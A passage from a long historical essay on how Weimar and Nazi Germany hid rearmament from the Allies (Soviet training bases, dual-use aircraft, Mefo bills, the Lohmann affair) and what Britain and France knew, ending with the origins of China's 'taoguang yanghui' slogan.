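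The cooperation grew after this exposure. The two armies had already begun to replace the factories with joint bases. Johnson counts four: a flying school at Lipetsk, a tank school at Kazan and two sites for chemical weapons. The flying school expanded greatly in 1927, within a year of the scandal.

The German staff at Lipetsk offered a six-month course for fighter pilots and another for aerial observers. The school had 66 aircraft in 1929 and trained more than 450 German airmen between 1925 and 1933. Nearly 1,000 Germans lived there at some point, including mechanics, engineers and test pilots. The school also tested aircraft, and Johnson writes that all seven German aircraft manufacturers secretly sent prototypes. Those tested between 1929 and 1931 included the Do 11 bomber, the Ar 65 fighter and the K-47 dive-bomber, a forerunner of the Stuka.

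The Germans flew planes across the border at night or disguised them as mail planes, and shipped other equipment by roundabout routes in crates marked "farm machinery". Lipetsk had its own customs office, so that shipments could avoid the ports and border posts that foreigners might be watching.

The tank school at Kazan was smaller. By 1929 German companies had built six heavy and four light prototype tanks, which the army called "large tractors" and "light tractors" in its correspondence. The Soviets lent another 30 tanks, a third of their production that year, so the Germans could practise battalion manoeuvres. Thirty German officers completed the course, and another 20 taught there.

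Because Germany hid some of its rearmament in the Soviet Union, it had to share the results with the Soviets. They took over the Junkers factory, and its engineers under Andrei Tupolev went on to build bombers that closely resembled Junkers designs. The Soviets also test-drove German tanks, sent officers to German staff courses, and stole blueprints when they wanted more than the Germans would share. By 1931 German scientists and engineers were running about half of the Soviet chemical weapons programme. Germany was strengthening a country that many German officers expected to fight. General Kurt von Hammerstein-Equord, who then commanded the German army, told fellow officers in 1931 that the relationship was "a pact with the Devil" but that they had no choice.

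The navy went to the Netherlands and Spain instead. Three German shipyards used secret naval funds to set up a design office under a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. The office kept in touch with naval headquarters in Berlin through a dummy firm. In 1926 the navy arranged for a yard in Cadiz to build a submarine the office had designed. The project gave German technicians practice and tested new features, such as torpedo tubes that did not release the large air bubble that usually revealed a submarine's position.

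### Hiding people

Officers going to Lipetsk first left the army on paper. They travelled as civilians under assumed names, took the course and then rejoined the army. In Berlin, the staff planning a future air force called itself the Army Command Inspectorate of Weapons Schools. It used false job descriptions to place 120 former military pilots in Lufthansa, the new state-controlled airline, and in "advertising squadrons".

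Much of this depended on real institutions. Germany opened its Commercial Flying School publicly in 1922, and the school supplied pilots to Lufthansa. It also gave future military pilots their basic training before they went to Lipetsk. A foreign observer could have known about the school without knowing that some of its graduates went on to Lipetsk. The navy had a similar arrangement with the flying company Severa, whose veteran pilots exercised with the fleet and taught about a dozen young naval officers to fly each year.

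As the number of trained men grew, ordinary records risked exposing the buildup. In 1932 the Defence Ministry classified its lists of officers for the first time. A careful reader could have seen from them that Germany had more officers than the treaty allowed and enough pilots for a sizeable air force. But classifying lists that had previously been open also signalled to foreign attachés that they now contained something worth hiding.

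### Airliners and tractors

The treaty left Germany its civil aviation, and the Allies gradually relaxed the restrictions on it. German officials argued that their country should be allowed planes for mail, advertising and sport. In 1926 the Paris Air Agreement let German companies build high-performance aircraft for air shows and speed records, so designers could legally work on many of the problems involved in building a fighter. That year the navy secretly bought the Casper aircraft company to test "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters, bombers and reconnaissance aircraft.

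The best-known dual-use design, the Heinkel He 111, came at the end of the period. The civilian version carried ten passengers for Lufthansa, and its designers put a smoking lounge in the middle of the cabin, where the military version would need its bomb bay. The military version went into mass production soon after the regime revealed its air force in 1935.

This understated Germany's strength rather than concealing it, since anyone could see the airliner and only its stated purpose was false. Krupp, the steel and arms company, likewise disguised its mass production of tanks as tractor production, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Tank Demonstration at a Harvest Festival in Brückeberg*. The Nazi government also tried to make the country look helpless. In 1933 it falsely announced that foreign bombers, by implication Soviet ones, had dropped leaflets on Berlin, and Hitler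 used the story to argue that Germany had no defence against its heavily armed neighbours.

### Hiding money

In the 1920s the chancellor's office and the Defence Ministry padded the military budget by asking the Reichstag for more than they needed for items such as parts and labour, then moved the surplus to secret programmes. A "blue" budget of 10 million reichsmarks for the aviation office paid for new airfields in parts of the country where foreign attachés seldom travelled. The government couldn't do without auditors, so a special branch of the national audit office handled the secret accounts.

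Padding works only while the secret programme is small compared with the public budget. After 1933 the Nazi government wanted to spend far more than it could hide this way, and it turned to Mefo bills, named after a shell company, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"). They worked as follows:

1. An arms manufacturer delivered its goods and received a bill, which was a promise to pay later, in the shell company's name.
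2. The state guaranteed the bill, so the manufacturer could exchange it for cash at the Reichsbank, the central bank, or deposit it at a commercial bank.
3. The bill formally fell due after three months, but the holder could often extend it for up to five years.
4. When the bill finally came due, the state redeemed it with money from ordinary government borrowing.

Until then, the purchase didn't appear as military spending in the government's accounts. A Mefo bill was a safe, interest-paying asset to the bank that held it. The bills began to circulate on a large scale in 1934. History Revealed's *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament* puts them at about 20 percent of the finance needed by 1939. Chambon emphasises how much they sped up rearmament in the early years, when secrecy mattered most.

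In 1936 Germany's published "white" budget came to about 340 million reichsmarks, while a secret "black" budget exceeded 3 billion. These figures almost certainly cover the air force alone. According to Nathan (1944), in *Germany's Expenditure for War*, the government had admitted to spending 763.7 million on the army and navy as early as 1933–34, more than twice the "white" figure for 1936. Chambon, using figures that the economic historian Michiyoshi Oshima compiled from German records, finds that air force spending rose from 60 million reichsmarks in 1932 to about 3 billion in 1936, which matches the "black" figure. The published air budget therefore showed roughly a ninth of the real one, but the regime did not hide its other military spending in the same proportion.

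Outsiders could tell that Germany's published financial figures were incomplete. Nathan notes that the government suppressed many essential financial statistics after 1932. In 1935 the German Treasury published an estimate that it had borrowed 4 billion reichsmarks since March 1933 without including them in the official debt. Readers knew from this that the government was borrowing secretly, but could not tell how much of the money went to weapons.

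Nathan estimated Germany's spending on war preparations before September 1939 by adding up everything the government took in and subtracting what it seemed to spend on civilian purposes. He arrived at about 75 billion reichsmarks. Sanz Bas, using the economic historian Albrecht Ritschl's later tables, gives about 51 billion for the central government's military spending from March 1933 to April 1939. The two figures cover slightly different periods and kinds of spending, but the gap is large given that Nathan studied the question five years after the fact.

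### The Lohmann affair

Hidden money also caused one of the programme's most embarrassing failures. CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, based on captured naval records and German cabinet minutes, describes how Captain Walter Lohmann, a naval transport officer, took charge of the navy's "black" funds in early 1923. The funds came to nearly 30 million dollars, mostly from selling warships that the Allies had ordered scrapped. Lohmann chose his own auditor, who had no authority to question what the money was for.

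Lohmann spent much of the money well, from the navy's point of view. He paid for the Dutch submarine office, the Severa pilots and several aircraft manufacturers. But as the funds ran down, he decided to replace them with profits from private business, though he had little talent for it. He backed one company that planned to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. He also founded the Berliner Bacon Company to win the British bacon market from the Danes, thinking that its fast refrigerator ships could carry troops in wartime. The company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

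Lohmann's largest mistake was funding Phoebus, then Germany's third-largest film company. He wanted it to make patriotic films, and hoped to use its foreign offices for spying in countries where Germany could not have a naval attaché. He gave it more than 2.5 million dollars, over twice its capital, and told his superiors about only one of the five grants. He himself signed a state guarantee for two of the loans. Phoebus also paid a salary to Lohmann's friend Else Ektimov, who did no work there.

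Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, noticed that Phoebus could still borrow despite being in worse condition than lenders would normally accept. A former director who had resigned in disgust told him about the guarantees and about Ektimov. Wenkel checked the story and published it on 8 and 9 August 1927.

The articles caused a sensation but did not reveal the secret rearmament. Wenkel thought the navy was subsidising right-wing propaganda. He mentioned Lohmann's links to a small bank, the Berliner Bankverein, but didn't realise that Lohmann had bought control of it to pay for nearly all his projects. A reporter who had followed that lead could have found the submarines. The bank's remaining private shareholders had a motive to help such a reporter, since the bacon company and other failures had reduced the value of their shares.

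The cabinet quickly put pressure on the newspaper, and Chancellor Wilhelm Marx spoke to party leaders to keep them quiet. Lohmann kept a reduced pension, partly because he had not taken money for himself and partly because a court-martial might have exposed the treaty violations. The defence minister and the head of the navy resigned. When the Reichstag debated the affair, the Communist deputy Ernst Schneller correctly said that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. He added that Germany's former enemies were helping as part of a plot against the Soviet Union, and few people took him seriously. The foreign press did not notice that Germany had broken the treaty.

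The Junkers leak eight months earlier had also come from a businessman with a grievance, and foreign spies played no part in either case. Secret programmes need suppliers, banks and front companies, and these contain people who lose money when a project fails and who owe the state no particular loyalty. Secrecy also made the failures more likely, because nobody with the authority to stop Lohmann knew what he was doing.

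Afterwards the cabinet created a commission to approve all secret military projects, made up of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office. A regular budget officer with no power to start projects took over the navy's secret funds. Secret naval spending then rose from 1.7 million dollars in 1928 to 5.25 million in 1933 without another such scandal. Johnson describes the government of 1926 as largely ignorant of what the army was doing in Russia, but after 1927 the cabinet could no longer claim ignorance of secret rearmament, because its commission had to approve it.

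### How strong Germany was in 1933

When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, fourteen years of evasion had given Germany trained specialists and tested designs but very few usable weapons. It had several hundred airmen trained at Lipetsk, about 50 officers who had studied or taught at Kazan, ten prototype tanks and a range of aircraft ready for production. Few of these men were ordinary pilots or tank crewmen. Twelve of 40 officers who took the 1928 course at Lipetsk became air force generals, and several of the best-known tank commanders of the Second World War first learned about tanks at Kazan.

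Germany had almost no industry to equip its forces. Its aircraft industry employed about 3,200 people in 1932. Chambon found a confidential government survey that put the number at 8,357 in June 1933, 14,811 that December and 126,656 at the end of 1937. *The impact of work creation, rearmament, public and private investment on production* (Fremdling and Staeglin, 2016) estimates that arms production, including suppliers, employed barely 200,000 people in the financial year 1932–33 and more than a million in 1934–35. These figures are approximate because they assume that the economy worked the same way in earlier years as in 1936, but employment clearly rose.

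Historians disagree about when this expansion became serious. Richard Overy has argued that rearmament became increasingly important only from 1936. Fremdling and Staeglin put the turning point in 1934, and *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938* (Ritschl, 2002) finds that military spending already exceeded spending on civilian job creation that year. The earlier date fits the spending figures better. It also means that Germany had to hide a large build-up for only a year or two, after hiding a much smaller one in the 1920s.

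Accounts also differ on how much the secret work of the 1920s mattered. Johnson makes the strongest claim, that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of the Soviet partnership. He argues that the prototypes tested at Kazan led to the Panzer I through IV, which made up most of Germany's tank production during the war. He also argues that the army kept up with foreign technology at a fraction of the usual cost by developing weapons in small numbers. HistoryNet claims more cautiously that Hitler could not have rearmed so quickly without the testing in Russia.

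The cautious version is easier to support. Germany had the world's second-largest industrial economy, and its aircraft companies were legally producing advanced civil designs. Not having Lipetsk would probably have delayed modern military aircraft, but it is hard to believe it would have prevented them. Johnson's case is stronger for tanks, because there was no civilian tank industry to learn from. In terms of the earlier inequality, D + R ≥ T, the secret work shortened the time Germany needed after 1933 to become safe from attack, though nobody has shown by how many years.

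Barton Whaley, the leading scholar of this deception, divides the interwar period into three phases: evading arms control until 1926, rearming in secret from 1927 to 1935, and rearming while bluffing from 1935 to 1939. The phases follow changes in German aims, but the people and methods changed less. Officers who had trained secretly under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler, built the Nazi air force, and Nazi officials kept separate public and secret budgets much as Weimar officials had.

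### The announcements of March 1935

The secrecy had begun to loosen before Hitler took power. After Allied inspectors left Germany in January 1927, it became safer to test weapons at home, which was much cheaper than testing them in Russia. Johnson attributes the closing of the Soviet bases in 1933 partly to Hitler's hostility to the Soviet Union and partly to his feeling that he no longer needed to hide. But according to HistoryNet, German military leaders had decided in 1932 to close the bases the following year, so Hitler can't have been the main cause.

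The new government continued to conceal rearmament inside Germany for two years. Hitler told his cabinet in February 1933 that rearmament came before everything else, and in 1934 the Defence Ministry set up a Central Bureau for German Rearmament to coordinate the many secret projects. On 9 March 1935, Hermann Göring revealed that Germany had an air force. On 16 March, Hitler announced the return of conscription, ending any pretence of respecting the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles.

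German History in Documents and Images attributes the open break to the regime's growing strength at home and abroad. There were also practical reasons to end the secrecy. Germany could not conscript young men without telling them, so expanding the army far beyond 100,000 would eventually require a public announcement. By the financial year that ended that month, more than a million people were working on arms or supplying those who did. As rearmament expanded, the secret became harder to keep and less useful, because Germany could not frighten other countries with an air force it did not acknowledge.

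Hitler announced the air force before Germany was strong enough to be safe. The Air Ministry appears to have been unprepared, since some of its new fighters still had no suitable weapons. It soon began to exaggerate its strength after years of hiding it.

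## What Britain and France knew about German strength, and what they did

British and French inspectors, attachés and diplomats left a detailed record of what their governments believed about German rearmament at the time. That record helps show whether hiding the rearmament made a difference, which German files can't show.

### The control commissions

The Treaty of Versailles set up three Allied commissions to supervise German disarmament, one each for the army, the navy and aviation. Article 205, reprinted with notes in the US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let inspectors go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished. Germany had to give them any documents they considered necessary and pay the commissions' costs, which came to nearly 22 million gold marks for the army commission alone.

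The inspectors could inspect and audit but not enforce, as Burns and Urquidi (1968) point out in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the American arms control agency. An inspector who found a violation had to refer it to higher Allied bodies, whose governments then had to agree on a response. The army commission had 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men for the whole country. It also had to work out what the treaty meant by "war material". One British general asked whether a field kitchen counted, and another noted that practically the same machinery made both sporting and military rifles.

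The Germans obstructed inspectors mostly by delaying them. The liaison officers who were supposed to help the inspectors would say they needed permission from a higher authority, or warn that a crowd might attack. Sometimes they failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks or factory an excuse to refuse entry. Inspectors also lost time to rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled as machine guns.

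Inspections almost stopped when the occupation of the Ruhr began in January 1923, and resumed properly only after an Allied ultimatum in 1924. On 8 September of that year the army commission began a general inspection and made about 800 visits in six weeks. It found that Germany had rebuilt its General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had not surrendered all its surplus weapons. The findings were public by June 1925, when the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) told readers in New Zealand that the commission had accused Germany of secretly keeping arms and giving young people military training.

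The Allies used the findings to justify staying in the northern Rhineland, which they had been due to leave in January 1925. They left a year late, with several violations uncorrected. In December 1926 they agreed to dissolve the army commission too, and its inspectors went home on 31 January 1927. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who headed the Allied military committee, announced that Germany had met its obligations. Time's *Momentous Transition* said this was untrue and that Foch knew it better than anyone. In the magazine's view, the Allies had settled for a Germany too weak to threaten France.

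The commission concluded in its final report that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything it could to obstruct the inspectors. The Allies sent the report to the League of Nations in July 1927. More than six years later, the minister Anthony Eden told the House of Commons that it was still in the League's archives (Hansard, 1933). Parts of it were published that same week at the urging of a Belgian senator. *Germany's Obligations*, a press report from November 1933, mentions hidden weapons, militarised police and an army whose regulations suited the forces of a great power.

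Burns and Urquidi conclude from captured German documents that the inspectors missed many details but no important violation. They concede that people who break treaties may avoid recording their violations. Their conclusion also applies only to Germany itself, since the inspectors had no right to visit the Soviet Union.

### Newspapers and attachés

After the *Manchester Guardian* published the Junkers story in December 1926, Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat who had led the German government in 1919, attacked the army's secret dealings in the Reichstag. The scandal did not persuade the Allies to keep their inspectors in Germany longer than planned.

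More details emerged in 1930, while the Soviet bases were still open. After a German officer named Amlinger died in Russia, the British journalist Cecil Melville published an account of the military arrangements in the *Sunday Referee*, and newspapers in Paris, Berlin, Warsaw, Vienna and Moscow quoted it. He expanded it into a book, *The Russian Face of Germany*, in 1932, drawing mainly on what German ministers, generals and politicians had already said. The *Manchester Guardian*'s reviewer doubted that the German-Soviet connection still existed. Melville's tone probably didn't help his case, since he predicted that German and Soviet cooperation would end in war, revolution and "the even more dreadful Black Flag of Universal Anarchy".

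British officers were less alarmed by much of the same evidence. In January 1930 General George Milne, the head of the British army, listed eight kinds of German violation, including illegal reserves, experiments with forbidden weapons and arms manufacture abroad. The British attaché in Berlin estimated that Germany had trained about 7,000 men beyond its legal limit in 1929. Milne still thought the German army was no threat to European peace.

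Colonel James Marshall-Cornwall, the attaché, described the violations of 1931 with some amusement. German units had anti-tank guns with wooden barrels, to comply with the treaty, but the carriages, shields and sights were steel. If Germany was secretly making real barrels, the army could fit them within hours. He also knew that Germany was still cooperating militarily with the Soviets. He thought that the danger was growing but not yet imminent, and that many of the treaty's restrictions were petty and out of date.

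Britain and France were right about Germany's strength at the time. In 1931 the German army had 70 military aircraft, and in March 1933 it had enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. It is hard to argue that secrecy prevented an Allied intervention before Hitler took power, because the Allies knew about most of the violations, and learning about the rest would have shown them a weak army preparing to expand.

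### The French dossier of 1933

The violations became more serious after Hitler took power, and French intelligence tracked them fairly well. In October 1933 General Maurice Gamelin told the British attaché in Paris that the German army had about 140,000 men, an estimate Burns and Urquidi consider quite accurate. French officers also believed that Germany was working towards an army of 21 divisions, exactly the size Hitler decided on late that year.

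France had already sent London a dossier on German rearmament on 4 August and asked for comments, but got no answer. The French ambassador asked again in September, and a week later the French premier, Édouard Daladier, raised the matter in person with the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon. In November Simon finally explained that examining the evidence might embarrass everyone during the disarmament talks at Geneva. The British ambassador in Paris pointed out that the War Office agreed with 90 percent of the dossier and asked whether Britain could at least say so. At a meeting in December, Simon gave the French foreign minister another reason, that most of Britain's information would not support definite charges.

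This is the best evidence that the British government avoided acknowledging what it already knew. Simon could easily have confirmed most of the French case, but France could then have asked what Britain proposed to do about it.

### Counting the German air force

The British worried most about aircraft because they believed bombing might decide a war within days. The future prime minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in March 1934 that air forces could destroy whole cities with comparative ease.

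*British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966) compares what British officials, politicians and newspapers believed with the figures that emerged after the war. Purves wrote before the British archives opened, so he relied on published documents, memoirs and official histories. Most of the figures below come from his study.

| When | What British air officials believed | What Germany had or planned |
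|---|---|---|
| Early 1933 | At least 127 aircraft fit for military use | 70 army aircraft in 1931 |
| February 1934 | 338 military aircraft, 62 of them unfinished | 840 military aircraft built during 1934 |
| November 1934 | 600 to 1,000 military aircraft | 565 fit for front-line squadrons |
| Spring 1935 | 1,375 military aircraft | Probably fewer, out of 1,888 aircraft of all kinds |
| Autumn 1936 | 1,100 first-line aircraft | The German government privately confirmed the estimate |
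| Early 1937 | 1,755 first-line aircraft by September 1938 | A much larger plan, in force by April 1937 |
| October 1937 | 3,240 first-line aircraft by the end of 1939 | About 3,600 in September 1939, excluding transports |

Purves dates the figure of 565 aircraft to the end of 1935, but this must be a slip for 1934, because Germany already had far more by March 1935.

The Air Ministry's estimates of current German air strength were usually close to the truth, though slightly too high in 1934 and 1935. They do not fit well with the pattern historians often describe, in which the British first underestimated the German air force and then overestimated it. The ministry's serious mistakes were in its forecasts. In mid-1934 it expected Germany to reach 1,440 first-line aircraft in 1942.

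Part of the confusion came from the term "first-line", which the Air Ministry used for aircraft in organised squadrons with large reserves behind them. By this standard, if Germany had 1,000 military aircraft, it could put only about 250 into first-line units, while Britain had at least 560 for home defence. In November 1934 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who soon became prime minister again, used this calculation to tell Parliament that Germany had less than half of Britain's air strength in Europe and that Britain would still be 50 percent stronger a year later. He ignored a revised Air Ministry forecast that Germany would have 1,300 first-line aircraft by autumn 1936.

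Four months later, Hitler told Simon and Eden that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. Germany probably had about half as many military aircraft as Britain. The Air Ministry rejected the claim, but the Foreign Office generally accepted it, partly because it could see no reason for German officials to exaggerate. Baldwin's assurance now looked foolish, and many people trusted the official figures less, even though those figures were right.

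The forecasts were too low for several reasons. British air officers expected Germany to build up its force as methodically as they would have, with pauses for training and reserves. They also assumed that Germany wanted only to match France, which would have 1,500 first-line aircraft by 1937. They paid too little attention to German factories, which built an average of 31 aircraft a month in 1933, 164 in 1934 and 265 in 1935.

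Better forecasts were available. Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the Royal Air Force, believed in 1934 that Germany could build up to 2,000 aircraft quickly. Officials kept his opinion from the Cabinet because they considered it "unduly alarming". Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had an informant inside the German Air Ministry and passed on accurate reports about production.

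Outside the government, most errors were overestimates. French officials and Lord Rothermere's newspapers claimed that German factories could soon turn out 2,500 aircraft a month, a figure based on the much simpler planes of the First World War. Germany had only just reached 700 a month when war began. In November 1936 Brigadier-General Groves, a well-known writer on air power, credited Germany with 2,500 first-line aircraft, more than twice the official estimate. He had confused the total number of military planes with the number in first-line units.

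### How Germany fed the fear

German officials sometimes encouraged exaggeration and sometimes discouraged it. In June 1933 an official named Bolle told the British air attaché that trying to keep air rearmament secret was useless. He later took this back, but the attaché thought Berlin had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react. On another occasion the attaché remarked on two new mail planes, and a German official's wife replied, "Oh, those will be two of the new single-seater fighters, I suppose."

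After March 1935 the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to look stronger than it was. It repainted old transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them over crowds in large formations, alongside fighters that still lacked suitable weapons. At air shows the Do 17 bomber outran several foreign fighters, but it was a hand-built demonstration model. The production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower.

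Secrecy made these displays more effective. In 1936 the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, warned German chambers of commerce that publishing figures on raw materials, employment or the location of certain factories would count as treason, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Secret Arming* (1936). Purves finds that foreign journalists, who could no longer get reliable information, began to infer the size of the air force from the size of the aircraft industry, and usually overestimated it. Secrecy had once made Germany look weaker, but now that everyone knew it was rearming, the lack of information made it easier to believe Germany was stronger than it was.

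Germany exaggerated its current air strength to the public but understated its future air strength to professionals. In early 1937 the Luftwaffe showed a visiting British air mission a plan for Germany to have 1,755 first-line aircraft in September 1938, almost the same as Britain's planned 1,736. This reassured the Air Ministry because it matched the ministry's own forecast. Within months Vansittart's informants reported that Germany had replaced the plan with a much larger one.

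The most famous visitor was Charles Lindbergh, the American who had made the first solo flight across the Atlantic. German officials let him tour factories and fly their aircraft, and he came away convinced that Germany had superior designs and could mass-produce them. He told Allied officials that Germany was so strong that military action against it would be foolhardy. His views reached the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, before the Munich conference of September 1938, where Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia.

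How much this mattered at Munich is uncertain. *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in *Aircraft Engineering*, noted that claims of German air superiority had helped shape opinion at the time, and complained of wild misstatements on the subject. *The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark, 2010), the standard study of British intelligence on Nazi Germany, argues that faulty assessments were crucial in shaping appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Germany to avoid war. But Purves thinks the government was well informed about most aspects of German rearmament.

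These views are closer than they seem, because an air ministry can count bombers correctly and still misjudge what they can do. Germany lacked the raw materials and foreign currency to build a large strategic bombing force, and its air force had to share what was available with the army. The fear that bombers could destroy London within days came mostly from British and Italian theories of air war, which were influential long before Germany had an air force to display.

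Germany's bluff may have discouraged Britain from fighting in 1938, but it also worked against Germany by encouraging Britain to arm. Alarming estimates helped British politicians argue against pacifists for a larger air force. Britain had already announced in July 1934 that it would expand from 844 first-line aircraft to 1,304 over five years.

### Deceived or unwilling?

Barton Whaley and others who emphasise deception argue that hiding its strength gave Germany the years it needed. This is true only if Germany needed the time, and Britain and France did not know something important and would have been willing to act if they had.

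Germany needed the time. Even in early 1935, many British observers thought its forces could not stop a determined French attempt to reoccupy the Rhineland. Hitler was also cautious until Germany recovered the Saar, a coal-mining region under League administration, on 1 March 1935. Until then, France might have seized the region in response to an open violation. Hitler announced conscription two weeks after the recovery. The timing suggests he believed concealment was protecting him, though he could have been wrong.

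Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming, and France had good figures for the army, but they lacked a reliable idea of how fast the air force would grow. This was a serious gap because the case for early intervention depended on how strong Germany would be in a few years, not on how strong it was in 1933. German concealment contributed to the gap, but so did the Air Ministry's assumptions and the decision to keep Ellington's forecast from the Cabinet.

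The hardest claim to support is that better information would have led to action. The Allies had disagreed about enforcement from the start. In 1920 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, objected when Foch wanted to accuse Germany of "bad faith", and the Allies settled on "lack of goodwill". France occupied Frankfurt and four other German towns that April without British support, and Britain also stayed out of the occupation of the Ruhr. By the 1930s many British officials considered the treaty unjust. Voters disliked the cost of rearmament, and governments still hoped that Germany would negotiate limits on arms.

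Britain and France did not act more forcefully after Germany's announcements of March 1935, which suggests that ignorance had not been the main obstacle. In June Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that effectively cancelled the treaty's limits on the German navy. In March 1936 German troops openly entered the demilitarised Rhineland, and neither country drove them out. This is only rough evidence, since Germany was stronger by then than in 1933, and its claims about the Luftwaffe may already have been frightening people. But an intervention would still have been much easier than it was three years later.

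Supporters of the deception theory often quote Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister. In a confidential talk to journalists in April 1940, later published in a collection of documents by the historian Hans-Adolf Jacobsen, Goebbels said that Germany's enemies had let the country slip through the danger zone. He thought that a French premier in 1933 should have pointed to what Hitler, the new chancellor, had written in *Mein Kampf* and threatened to march unless he went. Goebbels was boasting after years of success, so his account of the strategy may be too neat. More important, he was mocking the French for failing to act on public information, since anyone could buy the book.

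In April 1933 the British ambassador in Berlin, citing *Mein Kampf*, warned London that the Nazis had to rearm and meanwhile "lull their adversaries into such a state of coma" that Germany could fight them one at a time.

Deception and unwillingness to act also reinforced each other. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied self-deception in intelligence, suggested that British estimates stayed low because higher ones would have required the government to do something. Secrecy makes it easier for a government to put off acting, even if it is not completely fooled. Germany had taken care to leave little proof, which is partly why Simon could tell the French that the evidence did not support definite charges.

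Unwillingness explains the years up to 1932 better than concealment does, because the Allies knew about most violations and considered the danger small. The case for concealment is strongest in 1933 and 1934, when Germany was weak, growing quickly and still worried about French intervention, though the fate of the French dossier counts against it even then. In 1935 and 1936 the important violations were public, so unwillingness is again the better explanation. Bluff probably mattered most in 1937 and 1938, when it gave leaders who already wanted to avoid war another reason to do so.

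Britain and France went to war over Poland in September 1939, although the Luftwaffe was larger than it had been at the time of Munich. Britain had better air defences by then. Hitler had also broken the Munich agreement in March by occupying Prague, and after that few people in London or Paris still believed he would keep to a settlement.

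## What Chinese leaders said about keeping a low profile

The evidence about *taoguang yanghui* consists mostly of leaders' speeches, some of which the Communist Party published years later in edited collections. Nobody has files for China comparable to the captured ones that historians of German rearmament can read. The speeches can at least show what leaders asked officials to do. Leaders might have wanted officials to hide China's capabilities, or they might have wanted them to avoid taking the lead or to avoid quarrels, neither of which is concealment.

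### The four characters

In *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, the retired Chinese diplomat Yang Wenchang (2011) translates the phrase 韬光养晦 literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". He traces the first half to Xiao Tong, a prince of the Southern Dynasties (420–589), who used it for sages who withdrew from public life. Writers of the Song dynasty (960–1279) used the second half to describe self-cultivation.

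In *「韜光養晦、有所作為」政策の含意とその意義*, an essay on the phrase's meaning, the Peking University professor Zhang Qingmin (2009) writes that most Chinese people did not know the phrase until officials applied it to foreign policy. People who did use it usually meant hiding one's abilities and waiting for the right moment. A senior Chinese diplomat once explained it with a story from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The defeated warlord Liu Bei takes refuge with his rival Cao Cao and grows vegetables to seem unambitious. When Cao Cao remarks that the two of them are the only heroes in the land, Liu Bei drops his chopsticks in alarm, then blames the thunder. Cao Cao gradually stops suspecting him, and Liu Bei escapes and founds a kingdom of his own.

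In this story of deception, Liu Bei was hiding his ambition. He had just lost a war and had little strength to hide.

Western writers usually translate the phrase as "hide our capacity and bide our time" or "keep a low profile and bide our time". Zhang objects that "bide our time" suggests a future counterattack, which he thinks Deng Xiaoping, China's leader when the policy began, did not intend. He prefers "do not show off", which was suggested by Chas Freeman, an interpreter for the American side during President Nixon's 1972 visit to China. None of the four characters refers to time. The idea of waiting comes from how people have used the phrase, so any choice of translation implies a view of what the policy was.

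### Deng's advice, 1989–1992

In June 1989 Chinese troops killed protesters in and around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The United States suspended arms sales and military visits, and European governments and Japan took similar measures. Communist governments in Eastern Europe were also starting to lose power. On 4 September Deng advised China's leaders to observe calmly, hold their ground, respond coolly and get on with practical work.

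The published text of this talk does not contain the phrase *taoguang yanghui*, although many accounts trace it there. In *中国外交における「韜光養晦」の再検討*, a Japanese study of the phrase's origins, Yamazaki (2018) points out that it is also missing from the rest of *Selected Works of Deng Xiaoping Volume III* (1994), which covers 1982 to 1992.

Deng did advise modesty. He thought that China could largely modernise by the middle of the 21st century, but he told officials not to broadcast this or boast about it, and said that the more China developed, the more modest it should be. (Zhang at one point dates these remarks to 1991, but his page references suggest that they come from the September talk.) This advice fell well short of asking officials to stop foreigners from measuring China's growth.

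In 1990, Deng said that some developing countries wanted China to lead them, but that refusing was a fundamental national policy. He said China was not strong enough to lead and would gain nothing from trying, which on its face is not a case of hiding strength. He added that China still had to accomplish something in international affairs, using the phrase *yousuo zuowei*.

Deng used the phrase *taoguang yanghui*, according to the official chronology of his life, which a Party research office published in 2004. Yamazaki cites the only entry containing the phrase, from April 1992. In it, Deng said that if China worked in this low-key way for some more years, it would have more influence in the world and could become a great power. Yamazaki places the remark during Deng's tour of southern China, but the tour had ended in February.

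Some accounts credit the phrase to Jiang Zemin, who became the Party's general secretary in 1989. They are wrong if the chronology is right, but the Party compiled it after diplomats had been attributing the phrase to Deng for years, so it is not independent evidence. There is earlier evidence from 1991. In May a writer connected with a Party school in Wuhan attributed the phrase to the Party leadership. In September the *New York Times* mentioned a report that Deng had used it, and in November a Hong Kong magazine printed a 24-character saying of his that included it. Jiang may have used it in a speech in July 1991, but the only use in his selected works dates from 1998.

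The longer slogan, *taoguang yanghui, yousuo zuowei*, probably wasn't Deng's. Yamazaki found no published text in which Deng used the two halves together. Qu Xing, a scholar at the Foreign Ministry's college, was one of the first people to join them, in a 1994 article.

### From Jiang to Xi

Later leaders kept the phrase for more than a decade but changed what went with it.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Wording |
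|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | Foreign minister Qian Qichen, at a symposium on Deng's diplomacy | Observe calmly, respond coolly, hold our ground, *taoguang yanghui*, accomplish something |
| August 1998 | Jiang Zemin, to China's ambassadors | *Taoguang yanghui* and "accomplish something", both credited to Deng |
| July 2009 | Hu Jintao, to China's ambassadors | Persist in *taoguang yanghui*, actively accomplish something |
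| From 2013 | Xi Jinping | Strive for achievement (*fenfa youwei*) |

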